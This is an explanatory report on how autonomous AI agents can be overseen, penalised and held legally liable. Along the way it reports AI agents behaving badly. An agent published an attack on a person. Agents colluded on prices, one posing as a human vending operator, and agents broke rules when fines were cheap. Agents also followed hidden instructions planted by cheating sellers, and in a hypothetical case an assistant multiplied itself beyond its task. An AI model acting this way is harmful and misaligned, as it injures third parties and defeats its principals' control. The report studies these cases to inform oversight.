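A victim who doesn't know who runs an agent has nobody to complain to or sue. In the first days after the attack, Shambaugh could only ask everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The agent's operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

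*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a harder, hypothetical case set in 2030. A user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the user's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which agent approved the connection or on whose behalf.

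Economic activity can make an operator easier or harder to find. A bank can identify the holder of a debit card that an agent uses, while a cryptocurrency wallet leaves a public record of every payment but needn't reveal anyone's name.

Most business agents today run under a customer account with a contract and a payment method, so the assumption that an agent can be traced to an identifiable person or company holds well for them. But identifying the person behind an agent may not help much. Arbel and colleagues point out that this person may live beyond the reach of the courts or have no money to pay damages.

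### Harm comes from single outputs

Approval prompts and content filters usually check one output at a time, so they work badly when each step looks fine but the combination causes harm. Each request for time off that Luna approved might have been reasonable, but together the approvals left Andon Labs' shop with no staff. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar point about Project Vend, where no single output caused the trouble that ran through the whole month.

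Trading adds many small chances to lose money. If an agent places 5,000 orders of $100 each and overpays by 2% every time, it wastes $10,000, although no reviewer would stop an order for being $2 too expensive.

*Layered Mutability* (2026) argues that the main danger with self-modifying agents is the build-up of small changes. Checking each change separately would miss this, so the paper recommends regularly comparing an agent's behaviour with an earlier baseline.

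Still, a single action can do a lot of damage. The attack on Shambaugh was one blog post, and anyone who had read it before it was published could have stopped it. Checking individual actions also remains a good way to supervise agents that finish within minutes, because small errors have little time to add up.

### It stops when its user stops

The agent MJ Rathbun was active day and night for 59 hours and published its attack eight hours in. Its operator had told it to set its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, so it did not need anyone to start it. The operator could have shut it down at any time but left it running for six days after the attack and never explained why. Its GitHub activity stopped only after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

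Shutting down an agent may not stop everything it has started. Kolt cites research warning that people may also have to stop any sub-agents it has launched. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic emergency stop works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once an insult has been published or a payment completed. If the paper agent has signed a one-year supply contract, the office manager may still have to deal with the contract after shutting down the agent.

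The assumption mostly holds for someone working alongside a coding agent, because the agent usually finishes its turn quickly and waits. It fails for any agent on a timer, which keeps running until someone remembers to turn the timer off.

### Why owners can't fully control their own agents

Even a careful operator may struggle to get an agent to do what they want. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and it long predates AI. A person who delegates work can't see everything the agent does or spell out every wish in advance. In 1976, Jensen and Meckling divided the resulting costs into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on proving itself trustworthy, and the losses that remain despite both.

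*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the principal-agent problem to AI agents. Human agents may put leisure or perks ahead of their employer's interests. An AI agent has no such interests of its own, but it can still leave its principal worse off. An agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved because the instruction mentioned only speed. An agent may also rely on a seller's web page that its principal never sees and would not have believed.

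Kolt combines the economic theory with agency law, the body of law about people who act on behalf of others, and finds four problems that carry over to AI agents:

- *Hidden information.* It is hard to tell in advance whether a general-purpose agent can do a specialised job, and sometimes hard to tell afterwards whether it did. The law requires human agents to report facts their principal would want to know. Applying that duty to an AI agent means establishing what it "knows", which researchers can't yet do reliably.
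- *Discretion.* An instruction to make $1 million on a retail website leaves open which customers to target and how. Human agents have to interpret such instructions reasonably, and sometimes have to ask. An AI agent that asks about everything saves nobody any time.
- *Loyalty.* Even without selfish motives, an agent may serve the company that built it at its user's expense, for example by using private information for marketing. The user may not know that this conflict of interest exists.
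- *Delegation.* A human agent can normally appoint a sub-agent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. AI agents can create sub-agents themselves, and it is unclear whether a sub-agent should report only to the agent that started it or also to the person at the top.

### Do incentives, monitoring and penalties work?

Employers deal with these problems by rewarding good work, watching what people do and punishing misconduct. Kolt expects all three to work less well on AI agents.

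A bonus works because people want money, but Kolt quotes the legal scholars Lemley and Casey as saying that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Developers could try to train an agent to want its own money, but that would give it a reason to put its own interests before its principal's. Rewards also do little to fix incompetence, which often matters more than motivation. In Andon Labs' trial, for example, a bonus would not have made Claude Fable 5.2's adverts any cheaper.

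Agents are difficult to monitor because they can act faster than people can follow, and sometimes in ways nobody expected. Other AI systems can do some of the monitoring, but Kolt notes that these systems are prone to the same failures and may lead people to trust the agents too much.

Penalties may not deter an agent that values neither money nor freedom, and public disapproval might not either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that other parties restrict their dealings with an agent that breaks the rules, but says nobody knows whether signs of disapproval change an agent's later behavior. The restrictions would at least limit the damage the agent could do.

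Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that an agent doesn't need feelings to respond to a penalty, because an agent pursuing a goal will change its plan if breaking the law makes the goal harder to reach. For this to work, the agent must have something to lose, and the penalty must fall on the agent that broke the law. They illustrate the second condition with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets blamed for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. The same problem arises when an agent can act through copies.

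*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how models react to fines. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the models were told only that state rules required a certified supplier, ten of the 12 obeyed every time.

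The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Seven models obeyed less often. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%. The other five still obeyed every time. Some models apparently treated the weak penalty as a price worth paying. People can do this too. In a study of daycare centres, parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

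These results don't fully support either side of the argument. Many of the models responded to information about a fine, but an agent that simply minimized expected cost would also have complied when the fine was large. In another version, the prompt described certified suppliers as optional but made a $7,200 fine likely. Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time, even though doing so was cheaper on average.

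The company would have paid these fines, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would respond to losing money of its own. The models are also weaker than the ones in Andon Labs' December trial. But the results count against one-off testing, since a test with only the plain rule would have given Gemini 3 Flash a perfect score. Monitoring looks more promising, because the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasons in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, and a filter could look for those mentions.

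### Haven't firms, employees and trading algorithms always done this?

An agent's ability to persist and trade does not by itself show that existing institutions will fail. Courts, banks and auditors have learned to handle companies that outlive their founders, employees who spend their employers' money unsupervised, and trading algorithms that place orders faster than anyone could approve them.

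Much of how employers oversee staff also works for agents. An employer can give an agent a spending limit, require a person to approve large payments, and check the accounts every month, as with a new purchasing clerk. A trading firm similarly limits the size of an algorithm's orders. Some controls work better on agents than on people, because the operator can record every action, read the agent's notes, and test a copy on invented orders before trusting it with real ones.

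The threat of a fine can also work through the operator. A solvent company that has to pay for the harm its agent does has good reason to control the agent, even if the threat has no effect on the agent itself. This probably solves most of the problem for supervised agents at established companies.

The differences matter more as supervision falls.

| | Employee | Company | Trading algorithm | AI agent |
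|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy it? | No | Only by setting up another company | Yes | Yes, within seconds |
| How fast does it act? | At human speed | Mostly at human speed | Far faster than people | Often faster than people |
| How varied are its actions? | Very | Very | Usually limited to trading | Very |
| Does it have assets to seize? | Wages and savings | Usually | Its owner's | Usually only its operator's |
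| Does the threat of punishment deter it? | Usually | Through its managers and owners | No | Unproven |

*Copying* lets 500 agents with the same model and instructions make the same mistake at the same time, while 500 employees would probably make different ones. Dismissing an agent also achieves little if the operator replaces it with an identical copy. But an operator who finds the fault can correct all 500 at once, which no employer can do with staff. Copying also makes it easier to hide. Arbel and colleagues note that starting a new agent is vastly easier than stealing someone's identity or registering a company.

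Trading algorithms are faster than AI agents, but they work in markets where an exchange can halt trading. An agent might send an email, pay a supplier and publish a web page within a few minutes. The email provider, the bank and the web host can each block only one of these actions.

Most agents have no assets of their own, so a victim's compensation depends on finding an operator who can pay. A self-funding agent has money that a court could try to seize. Seizing it could stop the agent from paying for its computing, even if the threat of seizure never influenced its behaviour.

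*Fear of punishment* is the hardest thing to replace. Nobody can imprison an AI agent or a company, but a company's managers can lose their jobs or their freedom. Arbel and colleagues ask what would happen if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The company can't foresee or watch everything its staff do, but the employee can choose not to kill anyone, and existing law gives them a strong reason not to. An AI agent may have no equivalent reason. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible sanctions on agents, such as disabling them, modifying them, and taking away their registration or assets. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests lower scores during training in place of fines, and limits on access in place of bans. These sanctions could restrain or retrain an agent that has already done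 harm, but the prospect of them is much less certain to deter others.

The comparison with employees and companies is therefore most reassuring when a known operator can pay for the damage, and offers little reassurance in a case like Shambaugh's. If an employee had written the attack, the employer could easily have dealt with it by removing the post, apologising and disciplining the author. But Shambaugh did not know who the operator was, and the agent stayed online until that person chose to turn it off.

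## What happens when many agents deal with one another?

Agents that trade with one another could make deals that people would never have time to negotiate. In experiments, they have accepted the first offer they received and kept prices high without being told to. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, because companies have only recently begun using such agents and there is little public data.

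### What it costs to make a deal

Making a deal takes time and money on top of the price. Economists call these transaction costs, and they include finding a counterparty, bargaining, and checking that the other side delivers. Suppose an office manager's time is worth $30 an hour and each call to a paper supplier takes ten minutes. Calling ten suppliers costs $50, which is more than the manager is likely to save on a $110 order, so the manager sticks with the usual supplier. An agent could contact all ten for much less than $50.

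In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase used transaction costs to explain why firms exist. A company employs a bookkeeper partly because finding and checking a new one for every invoice would cost too much. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to do this searching and checking very cheaply, which could change what firms do themselves and what they buy from others. Agents could also bargain with many sellers at once and start much earlier than a person would. The chapter's example is an agent that begins negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027.

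A more ambitious prediction is that agents will improve matching. Deferred acceptance, a method from 1962, can pair workers with employers using ranked lists. Each worker applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, until the rejections stop. No worker and employer who weren't paired would then both prefer each other to the matches they got. Few markets work this way, because nobody wants to rank thousands of employers, but an agent could draw up the list from a paragraph about its user's tastes. A 2025 draft by Shahidi and colleagues describes an early test in which a model ranked online tasks from workers' written preferences.

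Lower costs don't guarantee lower prices. Economists once expected the internet to make prices converge, but it mostly didn't. Shahidi and colleagues think that if agents compare every price, sellers may make prices harder to compare, for example by revealing some fees only late in the purchase. An agent that describes its user's needs precisely may also reveal how much the user would pay. If a supplier's agent learns that an office is almost out of paper, it can charge more.

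The British research agency ARIA (2026) says that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. Shahidi and colleagues are more careful and treat the overall effect on people's welfare as an open question.

### When applying for a job costs almost nothing

An action that takes each person little effort can burden everyone when many people do it. Suppose a job attracts 100 applications, ten of them from well-suited people, and the employer spends three minutes on each. Agents then make applying almost effortless, and applications rise tenfold. Most of the new applicants wouldn't have bothered before, so only 20 of the 1,000 are well suited.

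| What the employer does | Hours of reading | Well-suited applicants it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Before agents: reads all 100 | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Reads all 1,000 | 50 | 20 of 20 |
| Reads 100 at random | 5 | About 2 of 20 |
| Uses a filter that rejects 90% of unsuited and 10% of suited applicants | 5.8 | 18 of 20 |
| Uses the same filter after agents learn to get half of the unsuited past it | 25.4 | 18 of 20 |
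| Charges a fee that deters everyone unsuited | 1 | 20 of 20 |

In theory, the application fee looks best. If a job is worth $2,000 more than an applicant's next-best option, applying is worth $100 to someone with a 5% chance of getting it and 20 cents to someone with a one in 10,000 chance, so a $5 fee would deter only the second person. But people often don't know how suitable they are, and someone who needs 20 applications to get a job would pay $100, possibly while out of work.

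Part of this has already happened. The 2025 draft by Shahidi and colleagues cites reporting that many firms now receive several times as many applications as in previous years. Chatbots that write cover letters are enough to cause this increase, so it isn't evidence about agents in particular. In 2025, Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, also introduced "pay-per-crawl", which lets site owners charge automated visitors. Fees for posting on social media remain a prediction.

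### A simulated market with agents on both sides

Researchers at Microsoft built a market to test what agents do when search is easier. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger version, in which 100 agents shopped for customers among 300 businesses represented by other agents. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent had to find the lowest-priced business that sold everything on the order and offered extras such as parking. It didn't know prices or extras in advance, so it had to ask.

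The researchers scored each purchase as

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. For an order that normally costs $20, paying $18 gives a benefit of $22 at a restaurant that meets every requirement and a loss of $18 at one without the required parking.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With ordinary text search, the commercial models did worse but still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest place with the right menu.

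Longer lists of options made the results worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. This is evidence against the prediction that agents will widen choice, at least for these models.

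The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60–100% of the time and the third almost never. In one test, even GPT-4.1, which compared offers the most, accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. In such a market, a restaurant gains more from replying quickly than from cooking better or charging less. A scaffold that delayed payment until several offers had arrived might remove much of this bias.

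Some businesses cheated by inventing awards, faking reviews or giving the customer's agent hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tactics almost completely. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the cheating business.

The market had no repeat customers or reputations, which protect buyers in real markets. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and no one appears to have published a rerun with current models. Newer models may well compare offers properly, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to today's agents.

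### Stronger agents get better deals

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted listings and haggled with one another on the company's messaging system. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody approved its deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and that people then exchanged the actual goods. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one they already owned.

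Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median item cost $12. In one run, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while in another, Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

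The average participant made about 5.4 deals in the real run, so a weaker agent would have cost them around $14. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

Anthropic concludes that people whose agent was Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals about as fair as people with Opus did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides). But 17 of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other preferred their Opus results. With so few people, that could be chance, or some of them may have noticed.

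Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference, so a better prompt may not make up for a weaker model. Equal budgets would not make up for it either, since every agent in Project Deal had the same $100 and those with stronger models still did better. Marginal Revolution's *Summary of a new DeepMind paper* (2025) describes a proposal in *Virtual Agent Economies* to balance power this way, by giving agents equal starting funds when they bid for resources.

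Anthropic observed this gap among volunteers trading household goods. It might also widen inequality in housing or employment, but that is still a prediction. Shahidi and colleagues point out that if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes, which would favour people who can pay. They also warn about "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. These agents are convenient but may steer users towards whatever earns the platform the most money.

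### Sellers that keep prices high

Sellers collude when they hold prices above the competitive level instead of undercutting one another. They can do this without communicating if each expects a price cut to start a price war.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. Each was told to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents couldn't send messages, and neither was told that its competitor was an AI.

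The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices quickly settled above the competitive level with both. The prompt that stressed profit brought the firms' earnings close to what a monopolist owning both would make. Prices were lower with the other prompt, which mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. The researchers also restarted some runs from an earlier point, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged more, which is good evidence that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. They repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the result held.

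Four sellers should find it harder than two to keep prices high. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which each unit costs the seller $1, the competitive price is about $1.33, and joint profit is highest when all four sellers charge about $2.05. A seller that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others stay at $2.05 raises its profit by about 70%.

Lee measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured:

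(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In tests of each company's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, four Claude agents captured 79%, four Gemini agents 72%, four DeepSeek agents 24% and four GPT agents none. The GPT agents' customers still didn't benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that collusion often breaks down when sellers differ. They ran most of their agents on DeepSeek-R1. They prompted "patient" agents, but not "short-sighted" ones, to maximise profit over a long period.

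| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's prices than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage a variety of algorithms. Lee's results make that look less promising if the variety comes only from using different companies' models. On average, Lee's mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. The only mixed market that was significantly less collusive had one agent from each of the four companies. Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' goals and information, which probably matters more than which company's model a seller uses. Using DeepSeek may also have made collusion look more fragile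 than it is with other models, since DeepSeek's agents colluded much less than Claude's or Gemini's in Lee's test.

In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini set the highest prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. A regulator targeting the first seller to raise prices would miss the sellers that profited most.

Agents that can send messages sometimes collude openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals in Andon Labs' vending simulation and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reproduces an email in which the same model, posing as a vending operator named Charlie Downs, suggested to a Gemini 3 Pro agent that they both charge $3 for water.

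*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging the agents for the damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to that level. The most effective remedy was a new competitor that entered the market at random.

All of this happened in simulations. The nearest real-world evidence concerns ordinary pricing software, not language models. Lee recounts that in German areas with two rival petrol stations, margins rose where both adopted such software, but not where only one did. That makes collusion between agents in real shops plausible, though nobody has yet documented a case on any scale.

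### When many agents share a model

A flaw in a popular model can affect all its users at once. Suppose 1,000 people each have a shopping agent, and each scam targets all the agents, with a 1% chance of fooling any one of them. If the agents' mistakes are independent, a scam takes money from about ten people, and almost never from more than 25. If the agents all share a model and its weakness, about one scam in 100 fools all of them and the rest fool none. The average loss is the same, but a bank or insurer that can cope with ten victims may not be able to cope with 1,000.

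Checks along a supply chain are also weaker when the agents share a model. If five agents handle an order in turn and each independently misses one error in ten, only one error in 100,000 gets past all of them. If they all miss the same errors, one in ten gets past all of them.

Using different companies' models helps only if the models have different flaws. In Bansal and colleagues' market, every model favoured the first offer, whoever had made it, but Lee's pricing agents behaved very differently depending on which company's model they used. These experiments show that models can share a weakness, but it is still only a prediction that a shared weakness will cause a failure to spread through a real market.

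### How open should an agent economy be?

One way to limit such damage is to keep agents' trading apart from everyone else's. Tomašev and colleagues describe agent economies as more or less permeable. Nothing agents do in a sealed economy, such as Microsoft's simulated restaurants, affects the human economy, whereas agents in an open one deal with ordinary people and businesses, as they did in Andon Labs' December trial. Project Deal ran three sealed markets alongside one whose deals people carried out. According to Marginal Revolution, a sealed system may be safer but less useful.

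Donnat (2026) argues in *Governing AI Economic Agency* that a single scale from sealed to open is too crude, and instead divides the boundary into six "gates". These control agents' access to legal standing, financial services, digital services, the physical world, scarce resources such as computing, and paid work. A regulator or company can open each gate, close it or attach conditions. The danger depends on which gates are open together and how much autonomy the agent has.

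Donnat illustrates this with an agent that trades shares for a firm, within limits on the size of its positions. Under pressure from competitors, the firm removes the limits and lets the agent trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). A person still has to sign those contracts. Later, for unrelated reasons, the law changes to let automated systems enter binding contracts, and clearing houses start accepting orders directly from agents. Each change looks reasonable alone, but together they let the agent take on large obligations faster than anyone can review them, with counterparties who may not know they are dealing with an agent.

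This is a thought experiment, and so is Donnat's more extreme case, in which an agent borrows enough to buy the company that deployed it. For that case, Donnat proposes a condition on the financial gate. An agent that can create sub-agents could still make ordinary payments, but would need a person's approval to borrow or buy shares.

Donnat says much less about the drawbacks of closing a gate. The main one is losing the savings that make agents attractive. If the paper agent can't pay, the manager has to approve every order. If agents can't offer paid work, customers lose a cheaper supplier, though human freelancers keep the business. Conditions have smaller drawbacks than a closed gate, but someone has to verify how each agent works, and Donnat warns that agents may misrepresent themselves.

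Giving agents too much access is also hard to undo. Donnat expects a drift towards openness, because firms trying to keep up with competitors give their agents more freedom, and institutions face similar pressure to let agents in. Business models, technical standards and users' habits then come to depend on that access. For example, a paper supplier might close its telephone order desk because agents place most of its orders. If a regulator then banned those agents, the supplier would have to hire and train staff while its orders fell.

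That is a good argument for setting conditions before agents are widespread. But a regulator that acts now would have to rely mostly on simulations, several of which used models that companies have since replaced, and could easily impose the wrong restrictions. Temporary conditions with a fixed review date would reduce that risk, provided the review happens before too many businesses depend on them.

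## Who is legally responsible for an agent, and what do current rules require?

Nobody can sue an AI agent, so any loss it causes falls on a person or company, sometimes the victim. Existing law usually makes clear who is responsible when an agent signs a contract, but it is much less reliable when an agent harms a stranger. Most rules written for AI deal with other dangers.

### A bad contract and a crashed website

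Suppose the office manager's employer rents its paper-buying agent from a software company, which runs it on a large AI developer's model. In January, the manager tells the agent to spend no more than $200 a month, then stops checking on it. In June, the agent accepts a supplier's online offer of 100 reams a month for a year, at $550 a month, although the office uses only 20 reams a month. The employer now appears to owe $6,600, when a year's paper would have cost $1,320.

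While comparing prices, the agent also requested pages from a small stationer's website thousands of times an hour. The site went down for a weekend, and the stationer lost $4,000 in orders.

The employer is the agent's principal, and the software company is its operator. In most US states, the likely starting point would be as follows.

| Branch of law | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
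| Contract | The employer owes the supplier $6,600 | The supplier knew of the mistake or tricked the agent |
| Agency | The same, by analogy with a purchasing clerk | The supplier knew about the $200 limit |
| Negligence | The stationer has a weak claim against the employer and a slightly better one against the software company | The agent also caused injury or damaged property |
| Product liability | The stationer probably gets nothing from the software company or the model developer | A defect in the agent injured someone |

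### Does the employer have to buy the paper?

A company whose AI agent makes a contract with a supplier is almost certainly bound by it. Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. China's E-Commerce Law similarly binds whoever uses an automated system to make a contract. This is a sensible default, because the supplier can't see the agent's instructions, while the company can check on the agent at any time.

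Agency law usually gives the same result. A human clerk with a $200 limit can still commit the employer to $6,600 if the employer led the supplier to believe that the clerk had the authority. This doctrine, called apparent authority, wouldn't help a supplier that knew about the limit, for example because the agent's payment mandate showed it.

But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool, not a legal agent. Courts can therefore apply these rules only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because a clerk who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the people they misled, but the paper agent has no money to do so.

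The employer could also argue that the order was an obvious mistake. In 2017, a fault at the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine resulted in the firm B2C2 selling one currency for about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that B2C2 must have known the buyers were mistaken. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. Because a trading program knows nothing, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known when writing it.

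That test suits a program that does only what its programmer specified, but an agent chooses terms that nobody had in mind when they set it up. Suppose the supplier also uses an agent, and that agent's notes record that a small office is ordering five times the paper it needs. It is unclear whether the supplier then "knew" about the mistake.

Courts have also had to decide when a company must honour what its AI system tells a customer. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

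The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in a case that became public in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. The court held that an AI system can't make a binding promise by itself and that the company had not adopted the chatbot's promise.

The two decisions can be reconciled, because Air Canada had put its chatbot on its own website to explain its fares, while the Chinese company had never given its chatbot the job of offering compensation. A paper supplier that sells through an agent is much closer to Air Canada's position, so it would probably have to honour a price its agent quoted.

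The employer may try to recover its money from the software company, but business software contracts often cap what the seller must pay. If the agent costs $30 a month and the cap is a year's fees, the employer could recover at most $360 of the $5,280 it will spend on paper it doesn't need. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software providers in the US have sometimes shifted the job of managing risk onto users, which works badly when users have little practical control.

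### Who pays the stationer?

The stationer has no contract with anyone involved. To win a negligence claim, it would have to prove that someone owed it a duty of care, was careless, and caused a loss the law compensates.

Carelessness may be the easier part. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the software company has 500 customers, each with a 1% chance a year that their agent crashes someone's website at a cost of $4,000. The expected harm is 500 × 0.01 × $4,000, or $20,000 a year. If limiting how often the agents can contact one website would cost $1,000, leaving the limit out looks careless. The model developer could reply that it doesn't control the scaffold, and the employer that it had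 no reason to expect a paper-buying agent to crash anything.

A bigger obstacle is that courts often refuse compensation for financial loss caused by carelessness unless there was also an injury or damage to property. The stationer lost only orders, so its claim may fail even if it can prove exactly what happened.

An employer is automatically liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, so if an employee had caused a loss that the law compensates, the stationer wouldn't need to prove that the employer had been careless. An AI agent is not an employee, but the legal scholar Anat Lior has argued for a similar rule. That rule would simplify claims, but it would also make a small firm pay for faults in software it couldn't inspect or repair.

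Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the loss or couldn't have foreseen it, so the law doesn't make anyone automatically liable.

Product liability requires proof that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over alleged defects in its app's design. That case concerned a teenager's death and ended in a settlement, so it offers little guidance on how courts would treat an agent that loses someone money.

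The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It also accounts for the possibility that a product will keep learning after its sale, and a manufacturer that still controls updates can be liable for defects that appear later. Both provisions suit long-running agents. But the directive compensates individuals, not businesses, and it does not cover purely financial losses.

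The European Commission also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, which leaves such claims to each country's law.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The best-known lawsuit over an agent concerns who is legally acting when an agent visits a website. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon alleged that the assistant did this without identifying itself and in breach of Amazon's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Its main claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law.

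On 9 March 2026, a district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon. About a week later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that order on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). It threw the order out on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

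The hacking law applies to whoever accesses a computer without permission. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that Perplexity's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The assistant therefore could not itself "access" anything. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers either, because its customers had used the tool from their own computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

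The court ruled narrowly, expressly leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including negligence law. The law firm ZwillGen says that a developer might control an agent closely enough to count as the one accessing a website, and that the line between a user's tool and an independent service will get harder to draw as agents become more autonomous.

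If the paper agent had run on the employer's computer, the ruling would suggest that the employer visited the stationer's website. If it ran on the software company's servers, the answer is less clear. The ruling doesn't settle who has to pay for the crash in either case.

Perplexity's victory also left its customers exposed, because a footnote in the ruling confirms that Amazon can still regulate users' access through its terms of service. In McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that people could face serious legal trouble if they had to check the terms of every website before sending an agent there. But he also notes that Amazon had made it very clear that it didn't want these visits, and that website owners need some power to turn away hostile traffic.

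The Ninth Circuit let its ruling stand on 10 September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

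Amazon took the same position on Muse, an assistant from Meta, which it had begun blocking the evening before. Shoppers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had agreed to. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent can use passwords without seeing them.

At a November hearing, the district judge suggested that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On 1 December, the judge cut parts of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). Amazon has not yet proved those claims. For now, Perplexity has won on who "accessed"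 Amazon's website under the hacking law, on one set of facts, and the rest of the dispute continues.

### How the EU AI Act applies to agents

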